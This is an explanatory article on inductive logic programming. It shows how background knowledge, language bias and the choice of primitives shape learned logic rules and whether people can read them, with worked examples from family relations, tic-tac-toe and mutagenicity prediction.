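# Whether background knowledge makes learned rules readable to people

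## Learning rules from examples and background knowledge

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Background knowledge consists of facts, definitions and theories that people give the system before learning begins. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and researchers have since applied it to problems ranging from drug design to food webs. An ILP system returns a small logic program rather than the table of numbers that most other learning methods produce.

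People choose the terms in the background knowledge, and the system builds its rules from those terms, but this doesn't guarantee that people can read the rules. Whether they can is partly a question of logic and partly one for experiments with human readers. The question also matters outside ILP, because researchers now try to place similar constraints on the internals of neural networks.

### Facts, rules and entailment

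The basic unit of a logic program is the atom. An atom consists of a predicate, which names a property or relation, followed by the things it applies to. For example, `mother(ann,amy)` means that Ann is the mother of Amy. An atom stated in a program about particular individuals is called a fact. Names of individuals start with a lowercase letter, and capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone.

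A rule connects atoms:

`grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part to the left of `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part to the right is its body. The rule means that A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of some C and C is the mother of B.

A set of facts and rules entails an atom if the atom must be true whenever all of them are true. For example, if Ann is the mother of Amy and Amy is the mother of Amelia, the rule above yields `grandparent(ann,amelia)`, with `ann` for A, `amy` for C and `amelia` for B. ILP systems usually also make the closed world assumption, which treats anything that cannot be proved from the program as false, so the program doesn't have to list everyone who is not Amy's mother.

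### The learning task

Running a logic program means going from rules to their consequences. ILP goes the other way, from some of the consequences back to rules that would produce them. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the most common version of the task. The user supplies background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples (atoms that should be true) and a set E⁻ of negative examples (atoms that should be false). The system searches a hypothesis space, the set of all the hypotheses it may consider, for a set of rules H such that:

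- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The symbol ⊨ stands for "entails". A hypothesis that meets the first condition is complete, and one that meets the second is consistent. Real data contain mistakes, so most systems relax both conditions and look for rules that entail many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, a widely used ILP system, scores a hypothesis by default as the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

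An earlier survey, *Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton and De Raedt, 1994), also puts conditions on the problem itself. B must not already entail all the positive examples, or there would be nothing to learn, and B must not contradict the negative ones. In the survey's family example, you know that a grandfather is the father of a parent, that Henry is Jane's father, and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, but you do not know what a parent is. Then you learn that Henry is the grandfather of both children. The hypothesis that accounts for this is `parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y)`. It meets every condition, but anyone who reads it and knows what a parent is will notice that it leaves out fathers, because no example required them.

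### Grandparents from mothers and fathers

Cropper and Dumančić work through a slightly larger family. The background knowledge is nine facts:

```
mother(ann,amy).     mother(ann,andy).
mother(amy,amelia).  mother(amy,bob).
mother(linda,gavin).
father(steve,amy).   father(steve,andy).
father(andy,spongebob).
father(gavin,amelia).
```

The four positive examples of `grandparent` are Ann and Amelia, Steve and Amelia, Steve and Spongebob, and Linda and Amelia. The one negative example is Amy and Amelia, who are mother and daughter.

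A common way to search for rules is to start with a general rule and make it more specific. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) illustrates this with a learner called ProbFoil, which starts from the bare head `grandparent(A,B)`, a rule with no conditions that makes everyone a grandparent of everyone, and then adds conditions. In the family above, the bare head entails the negative example, so the learner has to narrow it. If it adds `mother(A,B)`, the rule still entails the negative example but no longer entails any of the positives, and adding more conditions can't restore them. If it instead adds `mother(A,C)`, which requires only that A be somebody's mother, the rule entails two positives and the negative. Adding `mother(C,B)` as well excludes the negative and leaves one positive, Ann and Amelia. The learner can keep this rule, set aside the example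 it covers, and start again on the other three.

| Induced rule | In English | Example it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| `grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).` | A is the mother of B's mother | Ann, Amelia |
| `grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).` | A is the father of B's mother | Steve, Amelia |
| `grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).` | A is the father of B's father | Steve, Spongebob |
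| `grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).` | A is the mother of B's father | Linda, Amelia |

Together the four rules are complete and consistent. They also correctly entail three pairs that were not among the examples (Ann and Bob, Ann and Spongebob, and Steve and Bob). Some systems find a shorter program for the same relation by creating an extra predicate. Researchers still use the task as a test. *ANDRE* (2026) describes a learner of the same name that combines logic with the numerical training methods of neural networks. It learns the same four rules from a different set of mothers and fathers.

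### Why the examples are not enough

The five examples do not single out these rules. Take the first rule and change its last letter:

`grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,D).`

B no longer appears in the body, so the rule makes any woman whose daughter is a mother the grandparent of everybody. If we change the other three rules in the same way, the program still entails all four positive examples, and it still does not entail the negative one, because neither of Amy's children has children. The new program is absurd, but it meets the definition of the task as well as the sensible one does.

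A program that lists the four positive examples as facts also classifies every example correctly, but it predicts nothing new. A preference for short programs would not rule it out, because the list contains four atoms and the four rules contain twelve.

More negative examples would help somewhat. Muggleton and De Raedt note that in most applications users specify only the positive examples and treat everything else as negative. In this family, that would make the correct rules appear inconsistent, because Ann is Bob's grandmother but the pair would count as a negative example. If the user first listed all seven true pairs, treating the rest as negative would rule out the absurd program but not the bare list.

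The family has nine people and so 81 ordered pairs, and the examples settle five of them. If the learner may propose any set of pairs as the grandparent relation, 2⁷⁶ proposals fit the examples. Exactly half of these include the pair of Ann and Bob, and the same is true of every other pair that the examples don't mention. A learner with no other grounds for choosing among the proposals therefore has no reason to predict whether any of these pairs belongs to the relation.

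Machine learning researchers call those further grounds bias, which here does not imply unfairness. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) gives the standard definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the observed instances. Gordon and Desjardins's 1995 survey of bias selection broadened the definition and distinguished limits on what a learner can express from its search procedure.

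Every learner, including a neural network, needs a bias that favors some hypotheses over others. In inductive logic programming (ILP), the user writes down an unusually large part of this bias as readable statements. Datalog, a restricted logic language that several ILP systems use, requires every variable in the head of a rule to appear in the body too. This excludes a program that declares a relation true of everything, before any examples are given. A ban on naming individuals in rules excludes a program that only lists the examples. The background knowledge is also a bias, since a system given only `mother` and `father` cannot write rules that use marriage or age. Users add a language bias, which is a set of declarations that limit the rules the system may write, and a person can read these declarations and object to them.

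Some of the bias is less transparent. Aleph has many parameters, some of which change the order of its search. Cropper and Dumančić report that these parameters can strongly affect what Aleph learns and that even experts find them hard to set. People can read a list of the settings, but it is harder to work out from the list which rule the system will prefer.

### What "readable" can mean

Claims that a learned rule is readable conflate several properties: whether the rule uses human vocabulary, whether it is short enough to read, whether a person can use it, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the system really computes. Background knowledge most directly affects vocabulary. A rule written entirely in human vocabulary can still lack any of the other three properties.

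Length is the most obvious reason a learned program can be hard to read. Cropper and Dumančić give an example that decodes a simple cipher in which each letter stands for the one before it. Its predicates have plain names, such as `head` for the first element of a list and `tail` for the rest. But one of its two rules has eight conditions, and Cropper and Dumančić call the program "long and difficult to read".

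Whether a rule's vocabulary is readable also depends on the reader. In drug design, for example, the ILP system Golem induced a rule for when one drug is more active than another. It applies when the second drug has no substitutions at two positions and a flexibility above 6 at a third, and the first drug is less flexible at that third position and has particular values there for polarisability and hydrogen donation. A medicinal chemist can understand this rule well enough to argue with it, but most people can't, even though it is written entirely in terms people use.

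ILP researchers test a rule's comprehensibility by measuring how accurately people can apply it to new cases after briefly studying it. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed a standard he called ultra-strong machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, lists its requirements separately: better predictions, hypotheses in symbolic form, and better performance by people who have studied those hypotheses. If symbolic form guaranteed better human performance, Michie would not have needed the third requirement. Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language, but in their closing discussion they call explainability a "claimed" advantage and want more work on when it materialises.

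Faithfulness is ILP's clearest advantage. An ILP system returns an executable program, so the rule people read is the rule that runs, and nobody has to check it against a hidden mechanism. To predict who is happy from people's jobs and whether they enjoy Lego, an ILP system might learn the rule `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)`. A neural network trained on the same task learns a table of numbers that weight the features, as Cropper and Dumančić (2020) describe it in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, an early version of their survey. Someone may summarise those numbers, perhaps accurately, as "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy", but the summary is separate from the network, and nothing in ordinary training makes the two agree.

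The advantage has limits, even within ILP. It holds for the program as a whole, and a reader who takes the rules one at a time can still go wrong. TILDE, an ILP system that learns decision trees, produces this program for handling machines with worn parts:

```
class(sendback) :- worn(X), irreplaceable(X), !.
class(fix) :- worn(X), !.
class(ok).
```

The last line applies only to machines with no worn parts, because Prolog, the language that runs the program, tries the rules in order and stops at the exclamation mark once a rule has succeeded. Read alone, the line would mean that every machine is fine. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predicates are computed. If a separate image classifier decides which parts are worn, the rule faithfully describes how the program uses the classifier's output, but not what the classifier responds to. Some newer systems learn numerical weights over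 many candidate rules at once, and a single rule printed from such a system is faithful only if the system then runs that rule.

A faithful rule can still be false about the world, and this is where reading it pays off for anyone who has to check a system before relying on it. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes ∂ILP, one of the systems that train such weights. From facts about husbands, mothers, brothers and aunts in a royal family tree, and just two positive examples, ∂ILP learned what a father is:

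`target(X,Y) :- husband(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).`

The learned rule is that X is the father of Y if X is the husband of Y's mother. It fits both examples, Louis VII of France as the father of Philip II and Henry VIII of England as the father of Elizabeth I. A reader can see without further data that the rule will count stepfathers and miss unmarried fathers. Louis's first wife, Eleanor of Aquitaine, later married Henry II of England and had Richard I with him. If the background knowledge also included that Eleanor was married to Louis and was Richard's mother, the rule would make Louis the father of Richard.

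Someone testing the same system only by its answers would not find the stepfather problem unless they thought of remarriage or happened to test a family where it had occurred. A person can find the problem by reading the rule, but only if they can understand the rule and know that the system follows it. A rule that meets both conditions is inspectable. If the rule were instead someone's plausible description of a neural network, the checker might find the problem and correct the description, but this would not change the network's answers.

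## How declarations limit the rules a learner can write

Users of an ILP system must write declarations that restrict which rules it may write, because the hypothesis space is otherwise infinite. The main systems need different kinds of declarations. Progol and its successor Aleph take a list of permitted predicates with conditions on their use, Metagol takes rule templates, and Popper takes a list of predicates and some size limits. The declarations affect how many nonsensical rules the system can write and how long it takes to find a good one.

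### Mode declarations and the bottom clause

Muggleton introduced Progol in 1995, and Ashwin Srinivasan released Aleph, which builds on it, in 2001. Users of both systems write mode declarations, which state where each predicate may appear in a rule and what it applies to. Cropper and Dumančić give an example for a task about lists of characters, which includes these four declarations:

```
modeh(1,target(+list,-char)).
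modeb(*,head(+list,-char)).
modeb(*,tail(+list,-list)).
modeb(*,empty(+list)).
```

A `modeh` declaration permits a predicate in the head of a rule, and a `modeb` declaration permits one in the body. The first entry, the recall, is the maximum number of times a rule may use the declaration, and an asterisk means there is no limit. A user who knows that people have at most two parents can set the recall of `parent` to 2. The words `list` and `char` are types. A plus sign marks an input, which must already have a value when Prolog reaches that condition, and a minus sign marks an output, which the condition supplies. A `#` marks a constant, such as the number 3, instead of a variable.

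Under these declarations, the system may write `target(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B)`, which picks out the second character of a list. It may not write `target(A,B) :- head(A,C), tail(C,B)`, because C would be a single character and only lists have tails. It also may not write `target(A,B) :- empty(A), head(C,B)`, because nothing gives C a value. Both excluded rules use only permitted predicates, so a list of those predicates would not exclude them without the types and the input and output signs. The user must know the data well enough to supply these types and signs. Cropper and Dumančić warn that with a single type, no inputs or outputs and unlimited recall, the search quickly becomes intractable.

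Progol and Aleph then use the examples to narrow the space further. Aleph starts with an empty program and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a positive example that the program does not yet entail.
2. Build the most specific rule that the declarations permit and that entails this example. ILP researchers call it the bottom clause ("clause" is the logician's word for a rule).
3. Search the rules that are more general than the bottom clause for the one with the best score.
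4. Add that rule to the program, set aside the positive examples it entails, and go back to step 1.

A small case, adapted from Cropper and Dumančić, shows what the bottom clause does. The background knowledge describes two shapes: `s1` is a red square and `s2` is a blue triangle. It also contains two general rules, that squares are rectangles and that rectangles are polygons. The user permits six properties in rule bodies (red, blue, square, triangle, rectangle and polygon) and gives `pos(s1)` as a positive example. Aleph collects every permitted property that the background knowledge entails for `s1` and puts a variable in place of the name:

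`pos(A) :- red(A), square(A), rectangle(A), polygon(A).`

Any rule that accounts for this example can use only these four conditions. Aleph can therefore ignore `pos(A) :- blue(A)` and every other rule that mentions blue or triangles. Six properties allow 64 possible bodies, and the bottom clause cuts them to 16. These range from the empty body, which makes everything positive, to the body with all four conditions. By default Aleph goes through the 16 from shortest to longest. Progol instead uses A*, a standard search method that tries the most promising candidates first.

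Suppose the blue triangle is the only negative example. The empty body entails one positive and one negative example, so it scores 0 on Aleph's default measure. Each of the four bodies with one condition scores 1, and so does every longer body. The declarations do not rank "red" above "square", and only further examples, such as a red triangle, could separate them. Even `polygon(A)` scores 1, because the background knowledge has no rule saying that triangles are polygons, so under the closed world assumption the triangle does not count as one. A reader who took "polygon" in its usual sense would wrongly expect `pos(A) :- polygon(A)` to cover the triangle.

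Working from one example at a time makes the search fast, but systems that do this tend to learn overly specific programs, according to *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020). They also struggle with recursive rules, which refer to the relation they define.

### Filling in templates

Metagol's declarations are stricter. Its user supplies metarules, which are rules with blanks where the predicates go. Cropper and Dumančić use two of them for the family in which a learner has to work out what a grandparent is:

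```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,B).
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

P, Q and R stand for predicates, and Metagol may replace only these letters. ILP researchers call the second template the chain metarule because it links A to B through C.

Metagol finds replacements by trying to prove the examples. To prove `grandparent(ann,amelia)`, it first searches the background knowledge and any rules it has already learned, but finds no match. It then tries the first template, which fails because no relation holds directly between Ann and Amelia. The chain metarule requires a C such that Ann has some relation to C and C has some relation to Amelia. Metagol finds `mother(ann,amy)`, which makes C Amy, and then `mother(amy,amelia)`, which completes the proof. The replacements it made along the way give the rule `grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B)`.

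That rule fails for Steve and Amelia, so Metagol uses the chain metarule again, this time with `father` and `mother`. Once it has proved all the positive examples, it checks the program against the negative ones. If the program entails any of them, Metagol goes back to its earlier choices and tries others.

Metagol would reach the four grandparent rules this way if program length were not limited. In practice, it searches for a one-rule program first, then a two-rule program, and so on. It stops at three rules, when it finds a program that uses an invented predicate meaning "parent".

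The templates also exclude the absurd grandparent program, which the five examples could not rule out. Both templates require B in the body, and that program's rules omit it, so Metagol cannot write those rules. It also cannot list the positive examples as its program, because neither template produces a bare fact.

The same strictness excludes rules that people would find ordinary. A son is a male child, so a natural definition is `son(A,B) :- parent(B,A), male(A)`. The two templates above can't express it, because `male` takes one argument and every blank in them needs a predicate that takes two. The user would have to anticipate the form of the answer and add another template. Cropper and Dumančić consider how to choose metarules a major unsolved problem, and they regard Metagol as unsuitable for tasks whose predicates take more than two arguments.

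### Counting the programs

Because the templates fix everything except the predicates, we can count the programs that Metagol could write. Let m be the number of metarules, p the number of predicates that may fill a blank, and j the largest number of conditions in any metarule's body. To write one rule, the system picks a metarule, which it can do in m ways. It then fills at most j + 1 blanks, one in the head and j in the body, with p choices for each. That gives at most m·pʲ⁺¹ rules. For a program of n rules it makes this choice n times, so there are at most

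(m·pʲ⁺¹)ⁿ

programs. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, use the same count, written as mⁿp⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ, in a conjecture about how much people can learn from such programs.

The count is an upper limit, and often a loose one. It counts two orderings of the same rules as different programs, and it assumes every metarule has j conditions. In the family example, with two metarules and three predicates (`grandparent`, `mother` and `father`), the formula allows 2 × 3³ = 54 rules. If `grandparent` may appear only in the head and the other two only in the body, the true number is six. However, some metarules also have blanks for particular values, such as a number or a player's mark in a game, and the formula omits those choices.

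Adding a predicate to the background knowledge increases the number of rules a learner can write. With four metarules of at most two conditions each, two predicates allow 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules, and three allow 4 × 3³ = 108.

| Predicates available | Rules in the program | Programs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32⁴ = 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 4 | 108⁴ = 136,048,896 |
| 3 | 3 | 108³ = 1,259,712 |
| 3 | 2 | 108² = 11,664 |

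If the program still needs four rules, the third predicate makes the space about 130 times larger. If the new predicate expresses something that used to take several rules, and the program now needs only two, the space is about 90 times smaller than it was originally. Three rules with three predicates still allow slightly more programs than four rules with two, so saving a single rule isn't quite enough to shrink the space.

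Metagol tries short programs before long ones, so it would find the two-rule program before considering longer ones. An added primitive slows the search by the full amount only if it turns out not to help, but nobody can be certain which primitives will help until the learner has found a program.

### Learning from failed programs

A Popper user declares which predicates may appear in the head of a rule and which in the body, and limits the number of variables, conditions and rules, but supplies no templates. According to *Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021), the user can also declare types and directions, as in mode declarations, but does not have to.

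The minimal declarations leave a lot of room. If the user permits `targ` in the head and the list predicates `head` and `tail` in the body, Cropper and Morel count both of these rules as permitted:

```
targ(A,B) :- head(A,C).
targ(A,A) :- head(B,A).
```

The first rule has the same fault as the absurd grandparent rule, since B does not appear in the body. Users can exclude such rules by adding constraints, such as requiring every variable in the head to reappear in the body or forbidding two predicates from occurring in the same program.

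Cropper and Morel also give a formula for the number of possible programs before any constraints apply. If predicates take at most a arguments and a rule may contain v variables, there are at most vᵃ ways to fill a predicate's arguments. With h head predicates and b body predicates, there are at most h·vᵃ possible heads and b·vᵃ possible conditions. A rule combines one head with any set of conditions up to a maximum number, and a program is any set of rules up to a separate maximum.

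For the grandparent task, suppose the user allows three variables, two conditions per rule and four rules. Three variables can fill two arguments in 3² = 9 ways, which gives 9 possible heads and 18 possible conditions. The conditions can form 18 bodies with one condition and 153 with two, so there are 9 × 171 = 1,539 possible rules. These rules can form about 233 billion programs of one to four rules. Many of the programs differ only in the names of their variables, but there are still far more than with Metagol, whose two templates allow six grandparent rules. Leaving out invented predicates, those six can form only 56 programs of up to four rules.

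Cropper and Morel's system, Popper, searches the larger space by generating a candidate program, testing it on the examples and, if the program fails, adding constraints that exclude related programs. If the program misses a positive example, Popper can exclude every more specific program, since those will miss it too, and if the program entails a negative example, Popper can exclude every more general program, since those will also entail it.

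Cropper and Morel illustrate the loop with a space of eight programs, one of which finds the last letter of a word. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in *a* and "penelope" in *e*. The negative examples are that "emma" does not end in *m* and "james" does not end in *e*.

The first candidate is `last(A,B) :- head(A,B)`, which returns the first letter. It gets neither positive example right, so Popper removes it along with two programs that merely add conditions to it. The second candidate returns the second letter:

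`last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).`

Taking the second letter happens to give the correct answer for both "laura" and "penelope". It fails on "emma", where it gives *m*, so Popper removes this program and two others that contain the same rule plus another one. The third candidate, which reverses the word and takes the first letter, passes, so Popper finds a correct program after testing three of the eight. Without the negative example about "emma", Popper would have stopped at the second-letter rule, which is short and readable but wrong.

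Popper finds related programs by comparing their text. One rule subsumes another, and so is at least as general, if its variables can be replaced so that the two heads match and all its conditions appear in the other rule. This test misses some cases in which one rule entails another, but a computer can always complete it, whereas no procedure can decide entailment between rules in every case. The constraints never remove a correct program, and Popper tries smaller programs first, so it returns a correct program with the fewest atoms of any in the space. Two of Cropper and Morel's experiments had about 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules. A system that had to list every rule before it started could not have handled the larger set.

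### Deleting redundant rules before the search

Popper learns its constraints by testing programs on examples. Background knowledge can also show that a rule is useless before there are any examples. In the shape task, every square is a rectangle and every rectangle is a polygon, so "square, rectangle and polygon" means the same as "square". The 16 bodies that Aleph considers in this task therefore express only eight different conditions.

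*Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) describes Shrinker, a program that finds such redundancy automatically. The paper's opening example has eight predicates for numbers and lists, including `odd`, `even`, `head` and `len` (the length of a list). Even if each rule can have at most four atoms and four variables, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules. Any set of these rules is a hypothesis, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses. Shrinker looks for four kinds of pointless rule.

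| Kind of rule | Example of its conditions | Why the rule is pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | `odd(B), even(B)` | No number is both, so the rule never applies |
| Implication reducible | `int(B), odd(B)` | Every odd number is an integer, so `int(B)` adds nothing |
| Recall reducible | `head(A,B), head(A,C)` | A list has one first element, so B and C are the same |
| Singleton reducible | `len(A,B)`, with B nowhere else | Every list has a length, so the condition is always true |

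Whoever supplies the background knowledge doesn't have to state any of these regularities. Shrinker builds small combinations of conditions and searches the background knowledge for counterexamples. If it finds no number that is both odd and even, it prevents Popper from putting both conditions on the same variable. In a miniature version of the example with nine rules, these checks delete all nine before anyone specifies what the system should learn.

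Cropper and colleagues ran Popper with and without Shrinker on 419 tasks, including visual puzzles, board games and drug design. Shrinker had ten seconds for each task and Popper had an hour. With Shrinker, learning was significantly faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and significantly slower on 18, by about one second. The hour limit hides some of the gain, because Popper often ran out of time without Shrinker. With a 24-hour limit on some of the tasks, Shrinker cut the time for one game task from about six and a half hours to one second, and for another from ten hours to 33 seconds. Most of the benefit came from deleting rules with conditions that their other conditions imply, which on its own made 154 tasks faster.

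The effect on accuracy was small and slightly unfavorable, with accuracy rising on 15 tasks and falling on 24. The losses are surprising because Cropper and colleagues prove that Shrinker never removes a best program, meaning one with the fewest errors on the training examples and, among those, the fewest atoms. They trace most of the losses to a restriction in Popper, which does not allow a variable to appear twice in one atom. In one board game, Popper had learned a rule that used two variables for the same coordinate and required each to equal 3. Shrinker deleted this rule as redundant, but Popper could not write the shorter equivalent, which uses one variable twice in an atom. The guarantee therefore holds in practice only if the learner can write the shorter version.

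Shrinker also depends on the background knowledge being complete. In the shape task, the only red shape is also the only square, so Shrinker would treat "red and square" as redundant even if the user meant red squares. Popper favors short programs, so it would drop one of the two conditions anyway, unless the background knowledge included a red shape that wasn't square or a square that wasn't red. Shrinker mainly helps Popper finish, and it does little to make the final program easier to read because Popper already avoids redundant conditions when it has time to finish.

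### Permitted programs can still be long or wrong

All these declarations ensure that every rule the system returns has a form the user permitted and uses only predicates that the user permitted or the system invented. They don't ensure that the program is short. Aleph adds a rule whenever a positive example remains unexplained, so in the worst case it returns one rule per example. Metagol and Popper look for the smallest program, but the smallest program in a badly chosen space can still be long.

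Finding the last letter of a word, which is one of Cropper and Dumančić's examples, illustrates this. Given `head`, `tail`, `empty` and permission to write recursive rules, a system can solve the task for words of any length with two rules:

```
last(W,L) :- head(W,L), tail(W,R), empty(R).
last(W,L) :- tail(W,R), last(R,L).
```

Here W is a word, L is its last letter and R is what remains of the word without its first letter. The first rule handles words of one letter. The second removes the first letter and applies the definition again to the rest. If the user's declarations don't allow recursion, no program built from these three predicates works for words of every length. The system can still write a separate rule for each length, but the one for seven-letter words needs nine conditions: seven uses of `tail`, one of `empty` and one of `head`. Its predicates are as familiar as before, but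 few people would want to read it. If the user leaves out `tail` as well, the system can't write even these rules.

Tight declarations may therefore exclude the correct program. Cropper and Dumančić cite a learning-theory result that a learner makes fewer errors when it searches the smaller of two spaces, provided that both contain the correct program. A user who doesn't yet know the correct program can't check that condition. When the correct program lies outside the space, the original version of Popper may search the whole space and return nothing, which at least alerts the user. Aleph tolerates errors and can return the best-scoring rule it could write. That rule looks no different from a correct one, and a person has to read the declarations as well as the rule to find out what the system could not have written.

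## How the choice of primitives changes the learned rule

Most tasks have many correct programs, and the one an ILP system finds depends on its primitives, the predicates that the user supplies as building blocks. Sorting a list of numbers is a simple case. Lavrac, Dzeroski and Numao (1999), in *Inductive Logic Programming for Relational Knowledge Discovery*, supply `permutation`, which is true of two lists with the same elements in any order, and `sorted`, which is true of a list in ascending order. From one positive and two negative examples, a system can then learn this rule:

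`sort(X,Y) :- permutation(X,Y), sorted(Y).`

A rule that has Prolog sort a list by trying one ordering after another is easy to understand but impractical, since ten numbers have 3,628,800 orderings. Cropper and Dumančić supply different primitives for the same task, including `partition`, which splits a list into the numbers up to a given value and the numbers above it, and `append`, which joins two lists. These lead to quicksort, which picks one number, splits the rest into smaller and larger ones, sorts each part the same way and joins the results. Quicksort is fast, and you could do it by hand with a pack of cards, but it takes more thought to see why it works.

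### Two ways to win at Noughts and Crosses

Ai and colleagues describe two learners, MIGO and MIPlain, that extend Metagol to learn winning moves in Noughts and Crosses (tic-tac-toe). MIGO has three primitives: `move`, which generates legal moves, and `won` and `drawn`, which recognise finished games. This is roughly what people know once they have read the rules. MIPlain also has `number_of_pairs`, which counts the lines where a player has two marks and the third square is empty.

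Both systems learn that a move from board A to board B wins at once if B is a won board:

`win_1(A,B) :- move(A,B), won(B).`

Their programs differ at depth 2, where the player cannot win yet but can make sure of winning on the next turn. For this depth, MIGO invented a predicate that it named `win_2_1_1`. If we call it `safe`, MIGO's program is:

```
win_2(A,B) :- safe(A,B), not(safe(B,C)).
safe(A,B) :- move(A,B), not(win_1(B,C)).
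```

A safe move is one that doesn't let the other player win at once, so the program means "make a safe move that leaves your opponent without one". MIPlain invented a predicate too, `win_2_1`. If we call it `fork`, the players' word for a double threat, MIPlain's program is:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), fork(B).
fork(B) :- number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

In English, this is "make a move after which X has exactly two pairs and O has none".

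The programs are equally long, with two rules of two conditions each, but they require very different work from a person. After X places a third mark, four squares are empty. A person applying MIGO's rules in full must imagine O's four possible replies and X's three possible answers to each, 16 boards in all. A person applying MIPlain's rules looks along the eight lines of one board and counts pairs. At depth 3, MIPlain's program is longer than MIGO's (five rules against two), so the added primitive reduces look-ahead without shortening the program.

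The two programs accept nearly the same moves, although "exactly two pairs" looks too strict. If X could not already win before the move, X had no pairs, so every pair on the new board includes the new mark. If X now has three marks, only two others can pair with the new one. If X has four, only two squares are empty, and each pair needs a different empty square. X therefore never has more than two pairs, and O can't block both in one move. For X, the programs can disagree only when X could already have won or when the move fills the board.

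A drawback of `number_of_pairs` is that whoever supplied it already knew that pairs matter, so part of the strategy came from a person. MIPlain's rules also name X and O and apply only when X starts, whereas MIGO's work for either player. Comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of the primitive, because MIPlain also uses different metarules, learns from negative examples and selects efficient programs. Still, MIPlain could not have learned its depth-2 rule without `number_of_pairs`.

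A description of the board is easier to check against an actual board. At depth 3, MIPlain's program accepts a move if it gives X exactly one pair and O has a reply that leaves X with no pairs but still able to win at depth 2. The idea is that O must block. However, the program doesn't check whether O has a pair of its own, so it accepts a move to the top left corner that produces this board:

```
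X . X
O . O
. X .
```

Used alone, the depth-3 rules give X a losing move, because O can ignore X's threat and win in the centre. A player who tries the depth-2 rules first avoids this mistake, because those rules place X in the centre.

### From atoms and bonds to rings

The best-known experiment on adding background knowledge is in *Theories for mutagenicity* (Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues, 1996), which used Progol to predict which of 230 nitroaromatic compounds cause genetic mutations. Of these compounds, 138 are classed as mutagenic. Chemists had earlier found that linear regression worked for 188 of the compounds but not for the other 42, so the paper reports the two groups separately.

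Progol always had each compound's log P, which measures how readily the compound dissolves in octanol rather than water, and the energy of its lowest unoccupied molecular orbital (LUMO). At first, Progol's only information about the structure of the molecules was 12,203 facts about atoms and bonds. Imperial College London's data page, *Predicting mutagenicity*, gives the example `bond(127,127_1,127_6,7)`, which means that an aromatic bond (type 7) joins atoms 1 and 6 of compound 127. Srinivasan and colleagues then added general chemical concepts, such as methyl groups, nitro groups, several kinds of ring and the ways three benzene rings can join.

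| Method | Accuracy on the 188 | Accuracy on the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Progol with atoms and bonds | 82% | 83% |
| Progol with groups and rings added | 88% | 83% |
| Linear regression | 89% | 67% |
| Neural network | 89% | 69% |
| Decision tree | 88% | 83% |
| Always guessing the commoner class | 66% | 69% |

The regression, the neural network and the decision tree used log P, LUMO and two structural features that chemists had designed for these compounds. Given only atoms and bonds, Progol did significantly worse than all three on the 188 compounds. When it was also given groups and rings, it classified about 11 more compounds correctly, which closed the gap.

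The added concepts contain no new information about the molecules, since the rings can be worked out from the atoms and bonds. They could still help because Srinivasan and colleagues limited Progol's rules to four literals (a literal is an atomic formula or its negation). A benzene ring has six bonds, so no permitted rule could describe one without a predicate for it.

For the 42 compounds, Progol learned a single rule describing a five-membered aromatic ring with a particular double bond next to it. Srinivasan and colleagues present this as a new structural alert, a feature that warns of mutagenicity, and suggest that the bond stabilises the ring and gives the compound more time to reach its target. The same group's *Mutagenesis* (1994) had already reported a new alert that Progol found from atoms and bonds alone, without the richer vocabulary.

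The richer vocabulary mattered more for five compounds called acenthrylenes, which were less active than the chemists expected. In the regression, the chemists had used a yes-or-no feature to mark these compounds as exceptions. Progol found that all five have a LUMO of at most −1.145 and at least one five-membered ring. A chemist can apply this description to a compound outside the data, although it doesn't explain why such compounds are less active.

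Srinivasan and colleagues compare accuracy at the two levels of knowledge, not the number or length of the rules, so their experiment can't show whether the added concepts made the theories easier to read. Accuracy can improve even when there are no rules to read. In *Using Background Knowledge for Graph Based Learning*, Karunaratne and Boström ran a similar comparison with a program that extracts substructures from molecules and passes them to standard statistical learners. Labelling atoms with the rings and groups they belong to raised the best accuracy from 84% to 88% on mutagenicity and from 69% to 75% on a set of possible carcinogens. Their best results came from support vector machines, which don't return readable rules.

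### Missing primitives

Lavrac and colleagues also use a family example, in which the system has to learn what a daughter is. Ann is the mother of Mary and Tom, and Tom is the father of Eve. The positive examples are that Mary is Ann's daughter and Eve is Tom's, and the negative ones are that neither Tom nor Eve is Ann's daughter. With `female` and `parent`, one rule is enough:

`daughter(X,Y) :- female(X), parent(Y,X).`

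Without `parent`, the system needs separate rules for mothers and fathers, and the number of rules doubles with each generation. Defining a great-great-grandparent takes one rule with `parent` but 16 with `mother` and `father`, unless the system can invent the missing predicate.

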